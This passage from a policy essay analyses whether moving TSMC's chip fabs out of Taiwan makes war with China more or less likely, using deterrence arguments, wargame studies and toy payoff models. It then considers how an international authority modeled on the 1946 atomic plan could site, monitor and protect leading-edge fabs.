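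Most of what remained would also be in one country, the United States, which would have 28 of the 45 percentage points that TrendForce puts outside Taiwan, or 62%. Japan would have at least its second Kumamoto fab, but Germany would have no leading-edge fab. Wei says TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers, but in a war he might not have the choice, because the Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first in any American factory. A German company that ordered chips from Arizona would have to wait until the US government's orders were filled.

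## Whether moving chip production out of Taiwan makes war less or more likely

Fabs in Arizona would give other countries another source of chips if China attacked Taiwan. They could also make an attack more or less likely, and people disagree about which. The 1946 consultants expected countries to feel safer once the Authority had spread its plants among them. Much of the debate about Taiwan starts from the opposite idea, that having nearly all the plants on one island protects the island.

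### The silicon shield

Craig Addison, a journalist who covered the electronics industry, argued in a 2000 newspaper article and a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield*, that Taiwan's hardware production would deter China from attacking. Taiwan then made a large share of the world's computer hardware, which Addison compared to the oil of the Persian Gulf. The United States had gone to war in 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and he expected it to protect the source of its computers for much the same reason. He expected China to know this and hold back. Later versions of the argument add that China also relies on Taiwanese chips, so a war would shut down many of its own factories.

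If Taiwan's chip factories deter an attack by giving the United States a reason to defend the island, fabs in Arizona weaken that deterrent, because a country that makes its own chips has one less reason to fight for Taiwan. Vivek Ramaswamy, who sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, promised to defend Taiwan until the United States had semiconductor independence, which he expected by 2028. He said the commitment would change after that.

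But American interest in Taiwan is older than the chips. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons. In 1996, when TSMC was still a fairly small company, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

Dependence on chips is also a weaker reason to fight than the comparison with Kuwait suggests, because it gives the United States a reason to protect the supply but not necessarily the island. If Taipei gave in to a quarantine and TSMC's new managers promised to fill every American order, a president who cared only about chips might well accept that outcome. Dependence can also make it harder to fight. When Howard Lutnick proposed his 50-50 split in September 2025, he argued that the United States could hardly protect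 Taiwan while getting nearly all its chips from there. He was promoting a trade deal, but a country that loses its chip supply when war begins is poorly placed to fight a long one.

China's dependence on Taiwan's chips gives it a reason to avoid war, and moving plants to Arizona weakens that reason less than people tend to assume. In a war over Taiwan, Washington would surely stop sales to China from Phoenix as well, so China would lose the supply wherever the plants were. It would have less to lose only if it made more of its own chips or had already lost reliable access in peacetime. Both are happening. American controls have kept the best AI processors out of China since 2022, with changing exceptions. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) notes that Washington eased licensing of Nvidia's H200 processor in January 2026 and then cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies.

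Taiwan's voters would also have to want to keep the shield, and keeping it may cost them money. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, ran a survey experiment with 2,501 people in Taiwan in May and June 2024. Everyone read that Taiwan made 90% of the most advanced chips and that many people believed this helped protect it. Some also read that China, or the United States, was spending billions to catch up and could overtake Taiwan within five or ten years. Singer asked all respondents whether they would support restricting chip exports if this raised the cost of living by 10%.

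About half of those who had read no warning about a rival said yes, compared with 59% of those warned about China. A warning about the United States made no significant difference. Party mattered more than either warning. Among people in their forties who had read no warning, Singer's model predicted that 68.9% of Democratic Progressive Party voters would say yes, compared with 41% of voters for the Nationalist Party (KMT), which favours closer ties with China. Support also rose with age, from 47% of people in their twenties to 66% of those aged 70 and over.

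The experiment measured what Taiwanese voters would put up with, not whether the shield deters China. It also can't show how much belief in the shield matters, because everyone, including the control group, read the claim about it. But the result should worry anyone who expects Taiwan's voters to keep the fabs at home. American competition is the kind that moves TSMC's plants off the island, and hearing about it didn't make people willing to put up with more.

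Americans may be more willing to pay for the move. Singer cites a study by Clark, Kreps and Rao, who found that voters of both parties supported bringing chipmaking to the United States unless it meant severe price rises.

### What China could gain by cutting off the chips

The case for moving chip plants out of Taiwan starts from the harm that losing them would do to other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company. They expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, because AI agents running on those chips could do the work of a skilled labour force.

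Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI development would suffer far more than Chinese AI development. The West would lose its supply of new AI chips. China could withstand the shock because it invests as much in its own chip industry every year as the entire American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided, which was more than $50 billion. They think China might even gain a decisive lead, and they want governments to subsidise chip factories at home.

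If China feared losing the AI race, it could gain from an attack even if the fabs were wrecked, provided that its rivals needed them more than it did. ASML's refusal to send spare parts wouldn't remove this motive. Only plants elsewhere would reduce what China stood to gain, because its rivals would then depend less on Taiwan.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that the West has more to lose when it comes to new chips. China's own AI processors come mainly from SMIC, which would keep running. But China has little to lose partly because it makes so few AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Pham and Scholten say Huawei's AI chip sales have grown quickly since then. They put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing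 power at about 15% and the American share at 74%, figures that the Federal Reserve considers uncertain. Some of China's 15% runs on foreign chips, so its share of production is probably lower.

Whether China gained a decisive lead would depend on how fast it could add computing power. Suppose that on the day of the invasion the world has 100 units of AI computing power, 15 in China and 85 elsewhere, and has been adding 50 a year. Taiwan's fabs then stop, while fabs in other countries keep adding 5 units a year, and no chips wear out.

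| What China's own fabs add in the first year | Time to match everyone else if output stays flat | If output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units (5% of the old world total) | Never | Just over 5 years |
| 7.5 units (15%) | 28 years | About 3½ years |

China therefore gets a lead only if its fabs grow very fast for several years, without new foreign machines or parts, while other countries build nothing. Other countries would have time to build their own fabs at the pace of TSMC's first Arizona fab, but only if they started at once. The times in the table could be shorter, because the West's larger stock of chips would become less useful as they went out of date, and China might get some of the captured fabs running.

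The same reasoning applies to a blockade, which is an easier way to stop the chips. If other countries could make half of the chips they needed, a threat to close Taiwan's ports would worry Washington much less. But China would probably aim a blockade at Taipei first, and Taiwan's best hope would be that the rest of the world could not bear it for long. Countries with their own fabs could bear it longer, so moving production would quite possibly make a blockade more effective against Taiwan.

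### The network behind the fabs

Pham and Scholten think that people who talk about a silicon shield are looking at too small a part of the chip industry. Japan, they note, seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War because whoever controlled the land controlled the oil. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, its fabs would likewise be a reason to invade. The fabs are less worth seizing because they cannot run without foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

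Their article draws on an academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compares this kind of trade with ordinary trade across all international crises to see which crises escalated. The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each crisis as a combination of conditions, such as whether the two countries depended on each other for complex components. The method then identifies combinations that tend to go with a particular outcome. If ten crises share a combination and eight of them end without fighting, the combination has a "consistency" of 0.8.

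The study concludes that these production networks generally promote peace and that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine it. Its method suits causes that work only in combination, but unlike a regression, it doesn't estimate how much a given amount of trade lowers the risk of war. It also examines only crises that broke out, so it misses any that trade prevented. No past crisis involved an industry as concentrated as chipmaking. The argument about Taiwan rests mostly on the study's separate account of the chip supply chain.

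Research on trade in general gives some support to the idea that economic ties discourage war. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, which uses data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, finds that more trade made conflict both less likely and less intense. Because peace can also increase trade, the study relies on advances in air transport relative to shipping, which changed trade between some countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their disputes.

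That result is about how much two countries trade with each other. Moving fabs mostly changes their alternatives to that trade, since American fabs would make it easier to do without Taiwan. The evidence conflicts on whether such alternatives make war more likely. Some researchers, according to a Cato Institute review, find that trading more with the rest of the world also makes war between two countries less likely, because a country at war loses business with others too. But in a 2008 study, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found the reverse, because a country with many trading partners can more easily do without any one of them.

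The international relations theorists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin thought that dependence leads to conflict because it makes countries vulnerable. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) disagrees with them about trade as a whole, but it accepts that others can exploit a country's dependence and gives this as the reason for narrow efforts to build redundancy. Building a few chip factories in Arizona seems to be such an effort.

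Pham and Scholten make a similar distinction. They support building a TSMC fab in Arizona because it gives the United States some insurance while leaving the essential suppliers spread among its allies. They oppose rebuilding the whole supply chain inside the United States because a self-sufficient America would be less willing to defend Taiwan, and its allies would have less reason to act together.

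This distinction is less helpful than it looks, because ASML, a Dutch company, could still supply Arizona during a war over Taiwan. American dependence on ASML therefore gives Washington no reason to defend the island. If the danger is that the United States will stop needing Taiwan, it begins once Arizona has enough fabs and packaging plants, long before anyone in America can build an EUV machine.

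Pham and Scholten make a stronger argument about export controls. Every time Washington uses the supply chain as a weapon, it gives China another reason to build its own. Nexperia's Chinese unit moved toward self-sufficiency in this way when it lost its European wafers. If China no longer needed foreign machines, it could start a war without being hurt by their loss. Pham and Scholten want narrow controls, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

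They admit that this advice depends on when one expects a war. Broad controls give a few years' lead while China works on its own EUV machine. If the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming decades, keeping China dependent is worth more than that lead. Someone who thinks the next three years are the most dangerous could reasonably prefer broad controls.

### Whether Beijing thinks about chips at all

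Mark Liu, TSMC's former chairman, has said that semiconductors will neither cause China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading. Both claims are plausible, and David Finkelstein's list of reasons why China has not attacked does not include Taiwan's chip plants.

Christopher McCallion applies similar reasoning to American policy in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, a 2022 paper published by Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to fight fewer wars. He argues that a war to save the fabs would probably wreck them, and that making chips elsewhere would cost far less than fighting China.

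If Liu is entirely right, moving fabs abroad cannot affect the chance of a Chinese attack, and other countries may as well have them as insurance. But chips could matter without being the main reason for a war, since a minor factor could sway a leader who is nearly undecided. American intervention is also on Finkelstein's list, and Ramaswamy and Lutnick both connected chips with the defence of Taiwan. Chips could therefore affect China's decision by changing the likelihood of American intervention, even if nobody in Beijing considered the chips themselves.

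### What players do in wargames

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the United States, China and leading technology companies as they race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. In around a third of the most recent games, China's players moved against Taiwan mainly because of computing power, and sent troops to take TSMC's fabs.

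That figure describes how people played a game about an AI race. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments and companies. At a participant's request, the organisers had added a special rule for computing power, which must have drawn attention to chips. The figures come from what the three senior facilitators recalled in a structured interview. The games ran from September 2020 to July 2024, before most of TSMC's current plans for Arizona existed.

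After these invasions, American and other Western AI companies fell well behind, and China sometimes benefited if its players managed to restart the fabs. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that Taiwan was usually not decisive, and that cutting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it. They also saw quite a few games in which the side losing the race attacked late, to keep the leader from finishing rather than to capture factories. A real government in that position might see Taiwan's fabs as a target even if it had no hope of running them.

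In *Taiwanese Silicon Shield*, a doctoral dissertation at Salve Regina University, Keenan Harris (2026) adapted a game about nuclear escalation to include chip production. Concentrating production at one site seemed to delay the breakdown of deterrence but make it more likely in later rounds. Harris suggests that players felt forced to fight to secure the site or deny it to others.

The results are preliminary, and players may take more risks in the last rounds of any game because they won't have to live with the consequences. If the pattern is real, concentrated production would keep the peace for years but make the period afterwards more dangerous. Neither side of the argument would then be quite right, and the timing of the fabs' move would matter a great deal.

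### Attacking now or waiting

A state that expects to lose something valuable may fight while it still can. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of winning a war over an island. It values the island itself at *U* and the chips at *V*, including any leverage from controlling or destroying them. It loses *C* by fighting, whether or not it wins. An attack is worth *p*(*U* + *V*) − *C*, and peace is worth 0.

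Let *U* be 100, *V* be 40 and *C* be 65. The attacker has a 50% chance of winning today and, because it is building up its forces, a 60% chance in five years. An attack today is worth 0.5 × 140 − 65, or 5. An attack in five years is worth 0.6 × 140 − 65, or 19. If the attacker values gains five years away at, say, 80% of gains today, the later attack is worth 15.2. That is still more than 5, so the attacker waits and goes to war in five years.

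Suppose the chipmaker announces that most of its production will leave the island within five years, which cuts the future *V* to 5. An attack then would be worth −2, so the attacker would prefer peace. But an attack today is still worth 5, more than the attacker could gain by waiting, so it goes to war at once.

| Assumption | Attack today | Attack in five years (counted at 80%) | Attacker's best choice |
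|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs stay | 5 | 15.2 | Attack later |
| Fabs leave over five years | 5 | −1.6 | Attack now |
| Fabs leave overnight | −12.5 | −1.6 | Peace |
| Fabs leave over five years, but the attacker has only a 30% chance today | −23 | −1.6 | Peace |
| Fabs leave over five years, and the island's ally loses interest, so the attacker's later chance is 80% | 5 | 15.2 | Attack later |
| Fabs leave over five years, and the attacker learns to do without them, so war later costs it only 45 | 5 | 14.4 | Attack later |
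| The attacker never cared about chips (*V* = 0) | −15 | −4 | Peace |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the announcement provokes only an attacker that already thinks war is worthwhile and is waiting for better odds. If attacking today is worse than peace, worse prospects for a later attack don't change that. ODNI's account of how Chinese officials see a landing suggests that China is closer to the row with a 30% chance. If that assessment is right, the next few years would be a relatively safe time to move fabs.

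The table also shows that the usual warnings against moving fabs partly cancel out as arguments that war is imminent. If the fabs China hopes to seize are leaving Taiwan, it has a reason to attack early. If America is losing interest in Taiwan, or China no longer needs Taiwan's chips, China has a reason to wait, though the war would still come later.

In the example, an early attack makes sense only if *V* falls below 18.75, less than half its starting value of 40. Suppose *V* shrinks in line with Taiwan's share of production, starting from 90%. The economy ministry's projection of 85% in 2030 would reduce *V* to about 38, and TrendForce's figure of 55% would reduce it to about 24. The comparison is rough, but on these numbers production is moving too slowly to provoke a war or do much to prevent one.

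James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, explained in a 1995 article why a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. The side that is growing stronger would make concessions to keep the peace, but it cannot guarantee that it will honor them once it is stronger. In the example, the attacker gains only 5 from a war today, so an offer worth 6 should be enough to stop it, provided the attacker trusts the offer. The United States might offer to sell China a fixed share of Arizona's chips for twenty years, but nothing would hold it to the deal once the fabs were out of China's reach. Washington has tightened and loosened the rules on what China can buy several times since 2022, so China would be foolish to rely on such a deal.

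Fearon's argument holds only if the shift is large compared with the cost of fighting. If war costs the attacker 85 instead of 65, an attack is worth −15 today and, even if the fabs stay, −1 in five years, so the attacker remains at peace whatever the chipmaker announces.

Even this may not hold if Dale Copeland, another political scientist, is right. He argues, in Pham and Scholten's summary, that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. A dependent country that expects to lose its supplies may go to war to secure them. Japan attacked in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil. In the example, expecting a cut-off lowers the value of peace. Suppose war costs 85, but the country now expects a cut-off that would leave it at −20 if it did nothing. If the fabs are also leaving, an attack in five years would be worth −22,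 or −17.6 after discounting. An attack today is worth −15, which makes it the least bad choice, so the country attacks, though it would never have done so if it had expected trade to continue.

This may not apply much to the fabs themselves. TSMC already follows American export rules in Taiwan, so China wouldn't lose much access if a production line moved to Phoenix. Washington's decisions about who may buy chips affect China's access more. Moving the fabs quickly would be dangerous if China also expected the controls to be permanent, because it would then be losing both its supply and its chance to do anything about it. Clear conditions for lifting the controls, as Pham and Scholten recommend, would help, but China would still have to trust the United States to honour them. China might trust a promise more if it came from an owner that Washington could not overrule, with fabs in a place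 where Washington could not easily seize them.

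## Where an international authority could put its chip factories

Such an owner would resemble the Atomic Development Authority, but with fabs instead of reactors. Researchers who write about international control of AI often return to the 1946 plan, but they tend to focus more on who would run the new body than on where its plants would be.

### Siting in proposals for AI

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws possible lessons for AI from the early atomic negotiations. It describes the strategic balance, but none of its nine lessons is about where to put plants. The most relevant one is that international control has to arrive in stages, and each stage favours somebody. The paper quotes Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary in 1946, who complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium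 deposits. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its research and deposits before the United States gave up anything. A chip authority that began by counting every country's AI chips and chipmaking machines would put China in much the same position.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, include among their options an "International Monopoly", a single body that controls the most advanced AI, perhaps by controlling the supply chain for advanced chips. They suggest that it keep its infrastructure in a vulnerable location, so that any major power could stop its work with a conventional strike, or threaten to. They point out that Taiwan's chip factories are already in roughly that position.

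A vulnerable site would let any major power force everyone to stop, which reverses the 1946 idea. The consultants wanted every country with a plant to be able to carry on if the international arrangement broke down. Vulnerability could work for a data centre, since bombing it would stop its computing. It would work less well for a fab, because chips already delivered would keep running for years. A government whose industry needed the chips would also hesitate to bomb the fab, unless a rival had already seized it and cut off the supply.

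Emery-Xu and his co-authors also list what states would want to know before relying on an inspection agreement. States would ask how soon they would discover cheating, how long the cheat would need, and whether they could stop it in time. They would also ask where the major powers would stand if the agreement collapsed, and how to move from the present situation to the agreement. The co-authors conclude that an agreement may have to specify how computing power is distributed and how exposed the data centres are to attack, but they don't suggest any shares.

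Proposals that deal directly with chips mostly cover what happens after they leave the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing the best chips. A registry, random audits and features built into the chips would help enforce the ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes capping how many chips the world makes, but it lists no rule about where to make them.

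### How a fab differs from an atomic plant

A seized chip factory would behave differently from a seized atomic plant in several ways, so a plan for siting chip factories could not copy the one from 1946.

Under the 1946 plan the Authority would have kept most of the dangerous material in its own plants and stores. Chips, by contrast, leave the fab soon after they are finished and accumulate in data centres. This gives other countries more warning when one country seizes a fab, because its new chips have to compete with all those that other countries already have. The warning time is much shorter if the country seizing the fab already has most of the data centres. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74%. If the United States kept all of that for itself, the balance ratio for existing chips would be 26/74, or 0.35, however well an authority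 had spread the fabs. Most of those data centres already belong to American companies, so the US government would not need to seize them.

A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab, but a host country that seized a fab could get finished wafers sooner because the fab would already hold wafers at every stage. If the country wanted a different chip, it would need new masks and would have to wait about three months for the first wafers. That delay would give other hosts more warning time, but they would use up most of it waiting just as long for chips after switching their own fabs to emergency orders.

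Dependence on outside supplies lengthens the warning time most, since a boycotted fab would probably stop before it had made enough chips to matter. But this dependence restrains some hosts much more than others. The Netherlands and Japan could stop a fab in China by cutting off its supplies, and would probably be willing to. They would find it harder to do this to a fab in Arizona, partly because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

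A seized fab that cannot get new machines falls further behind every year, so the seizer may never gain an important advantage. But the chips in other countries' data centres also wear out, which helps the seizer. In the earlier model, an invader with 90% of the world's output caught up with everyone else's stock of chips in two and a half years. If data centres retire their chips after four years, it catches up in just under two years.

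Ageing also makes the siting plan hard to maintain. Hanford's first reactor ran, with one break, from 1944 to 1968, so a balance of reactors between countries could have lasted a generation. A fab needs new machines every few years to stay at the leading edge, so governments that agreed on a balance of fabs in 2030 would have to renew it by about 2035. The first country to get each new process would also briefly have all the capacity for it.

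### Three ways to place ten fabs

Suppose an authority owns ten equal fabs and nobody else has any. The table gives the ratio for three ways of placing them.

| Plan | Where the fabs are | What happens | Fabs left with others | Balance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Taiwan 8, United States 2 | An invader takes Taiwan's | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | Taiwan 4, United States 3, Japan 2, Germany 1 | An invader takes Taiwan's | 6 | 1.5 |
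| C | United States 3, China 3, third countries 4 | Either power seizes its own | 7 | 2.3 |

Plan A is a little better than the real position at the end of 2026. Plan B goes further in the direction TSMC is already taking, except that the real plant in Germany will not make leading-edge chips. Plan B's ratio of 1.5 depends on allies cooperating, because the United States alone would have three fabs to the invader's four. The United States and Japan together would have five. If the fighting destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the world would keep 60% of its supply under Plan B and 20% under Plan A.

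Money would not be the main obstacle to Plan B or Plan C. TSMC is spending $265 billion on at least twelve plants in Arizona, or no more than about $22 billion each. At that price, moving from Plan A to Plan B would take four new fabs and cost nearly $90 billion. Moving from Plan A to Plan C would take up to eight and cost about $175 billion, less than three years of TSMC's present capital spending.

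Plan B, like TSMC's actual expansion, gives China no protection if the host countries cut it off. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. If Beijing rejected Plan B for that reason, the authority would add little to what TSMC's expansion already offers.

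Plan C would give China something to lose, but it would also give China the leading-edge fabs and EUV machines that American export controls are meant to keep from it. Even without a seizure, Chinese engineers could study the machines for years. China would need only police to seize the three fabs on its soil, whereas taking Taiwan's would require an amphibious invasion. So Plan C would make a seizure less rewarding but much easier. Washington might still consider the plan if China also put its own advanced chip lines under the authority. Otherwise the ratio would be misleading, because it would leave those lines out. If they were equivalent to two fabs, a seizure would leave China with five against seven, a ratio of 1.4.

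The ratio of 2.3 also depends on the third countries opposing whichever power broke the agreement. If they stayed neutral, each power would face only the other's three fabs, for a ratio of 1, which is all the 1946 consultants claimed to offer. If the United States seized its fabs and all the third countries took its side, China would have three fabs against seven, a ratio of 0.43. Both powers would therefore fight hard over which countries counted as neutral. If the suppliers also sided with the United States, China's three fabs would soon stop, and the balance would be even worse for China than 0.43.

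### Easy counting or a better balance

Plans B and C would also make an authority's monitoring harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys twenty ways of controlling AI through its hardware and argues that they are feasible partly because so few companies make the chips. Some of the most useful ones, such as meters inside the chip that count its calculations, would take eighteen months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. Ansari thinks chipmaking may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. An authority that spread its fabs across countries could lose the concentration that helps make its other controls workable.

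Spreading the factories across countries would also give the authority more hosts with a reason to cheat. Counting wafers is easier than measuring plutonium, because a fab tracks each wafer individually. The easiest way to cheat would probably be to lie about how many chips work. Suppose a fab makes 25,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI processors. If managers understate the yield by one percentage point and hide the extra chips, they gain 15,000 processors a month, or 180,000 a year. That is close to the 200,000 AI chips that an American official thought was the most Huawei could make in 2025. The processors would still need memory and packaging, so inspectors would have to watch those plants too.

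More sites could help the inspectors in one way. If ten fabs ran the same process, inspectors could compare their yields and ask questions about any fab whose yield was oddly low. A single fab would not allow this comparison, though it would have staff from every member country with good reason to watch each other.

Know-how is harder to deal with, because each new host would need thousands of engineers who could run a leading-edge fab, and some of them could later help their government build its own. A chip authority would have less to fear from this than the atomic authority proposed in 1946, as long as nobody can build a leading-edge fab without buying EUV machines from ASML. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

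This suggests that the authority could partly meet both aims by spreading the fabs but keeping all production of EUV machines in the Netherlands, where it could count every machine that left. But the Netherlands could then shut down everyone else's fabs, and whoever could put enough pressure on the Dutch government would share that power. China would have good reason to think that this meant the United States. A second maker of EUV machines in China would correct this imbalance, but it would remove the control that made it fairly safe to spread the fabs.

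### Small neutral hosts

Putting the fabs in small countries outside both camps seems to avoid the rivalry. A small country would have little use for a fab's entire output and would be easy to punish if it seized the fab. With ten fabs in ten such countries, any single seizure would leave nine fabs elsewhere for the one seized.

The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2017, is a modest precedent. It holds reactor fuel for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions it, along with the Atomic Development Authority, as an example of an international body that holds dangerous technology. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to arrange transit with Russia and China. If a neighbour closed the border, the uranium could stay in storage for years, but a chip factory in the same place would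 soon run short of parts.

Small hosts are also easy to invade, and neutrality has often failed to protect them. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though the great powers, including Prussia, had guaranteed its neutrality in 1839. In May 1940 Britain occupied Iceland, which was neutral and had almost no means of resisting, largely to keep Germany from getting there first. A neighbour might likewise invade a small country with a leading-edge fab because it expected a rival to take the chips, even if it didn't want them itself.

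It therefore makes sense to count the fabs that each power could seize abroad as well as those on its own soil. If China could quickly occupy one of the third countries in Plan C, it would hold four fabs and the ratio would fall to 1.5. If it could occupy two, the ratio would fall to 1. Choosing hosts far from both powers would help, but many countries far from China are allies of the United States or depend on it for their defence. Pressure short of an invasion could also be enough. The Dutch government backed down over Nexperia, even though the Netherlands belongs to NATO and is richer than most possible hosts.

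It is also unclear why a small country would agree to host the factories. It would gain jobs and tax revenue but become a target. Any host would probably ask one major power to promise to defend it, and the other would then stop regarding it as neutral.

### What a siting clause would need

A chip authority's charter would have to limit each country's share of capacity at each stage of production and for each new generation of process. If the limit covered only fabs, a country with few of them could still hold most of the packaging lines. The charter itself should fix the shares, as the UN negotiators of 1947 intended with their quotas. Percentages would work better than numbers of plants because the industry is growing rapidly.

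Limits on stocks would have to cover supplies at each fab as well as finished chips. Suppose a country seizes three of the ten fabs in Plan C, with a month's finished chips on site and enough supplies to run for two more months. It would get about 7.5% of what all ten fabs make in a year. With a year's supplies, it would get almost a third. But small stocks would make every fab more vulnerable to disruption, and a fairly short blockade could halt production on an island. The clause would also need to limit chips in data centres, which would require a registry like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The United States would find that limit the hardest to accept.

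Governments would then have to agree on what counts as a seizure. Soldiers occupying a fab would clearly count, but it would be unclear whether a ministerial order like the one at Nexperia did. An order to serve the host's own army first, or a ban on exporting finished chips, could have almost the same effect as a takeover. The other members might therefore treat a fab as seized if the authority's staff had been unable to send chips to entitled buyers for ten days, with no accident to explain it. This test would also cover a blockade. Members would need to distinguish a host that broke the rules from one that had been invaded, because an invaded host should keep its claim to chips from the other fabs.

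The response would have to be automatic, or nearly so. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the threat of later retaliation could fail with advanced AI, because the first country to break an agreement might become too powerful for anyone to punish. The obvious automatic response is for suppliers to stop providing machine service, spare parts and chemicals. They can do this within days, and it can be reversed after a false alarm, unlike wrecking the machines. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) similarly suggested that states refuse to export specialised hardware to places that do not meet agreed AI standards. The suppliers' governments would have to write this cutoff into national law beforehand, and the Dutch would have to be ready to apply it to plants in Arizona.

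The chips might eventually carry a similar safeguard. Ansari describes designs in which each chip can do only a set number of calculations before someone with the right key must renew its allowance. A chip in a seized data centre would stop working when its allowance ran out. A seized fab would also keep building the lock into new chips until the seizer redesigned the masks. Nobody has shown that such locks would resist a determined government, and it might well be impossible to add them to chips already in use.

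Finally, the clause would have to set the order of construction. The 1946 plan left this to later negotiation, which gave the United States an advantage. Setting the order is easier for chips because fabs become outdated quickly. The authority could build the next generation of fabs according to the new plan and let the older ones fall behind, without having to dismantle Taiwan's. One possible order for Plan C is to start with third countries and then always open fabs in pairs, one in the United States and one in China.

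| Step | New fabs | United States | China | Third countries | Ratio if either power seizes its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two in third countries | 0 | 0 | 2 | Nothing to seize |
| 2 | One in each power | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | One in a third country | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | One in each power | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | One in a third country | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | One in each power | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.3 |

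In this order, neither power ever faces a ratio below 2.3 for the new generation. Taiwan's position would be more awkward, because it would need a good reason to give up its lead. The timing problem would also return, since China might prefer to act before Taiwan's older fabs lost their value. Hosting one of the third-country fabs might persuade Taiwan, but Beijing would object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a country. Taiwan may be able to join under another status, as it did in 2002 when it entered the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

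Pairing the fabs would also be difficult, because they take years to build and two on different continents would rarely be ready in the same month. The authority would have to keep the first idle until the second was finished. A $22 billion fab that is out of date in five years loses more than $4 billion for each idle year, and the members would have to agree beforehand on who would pay.
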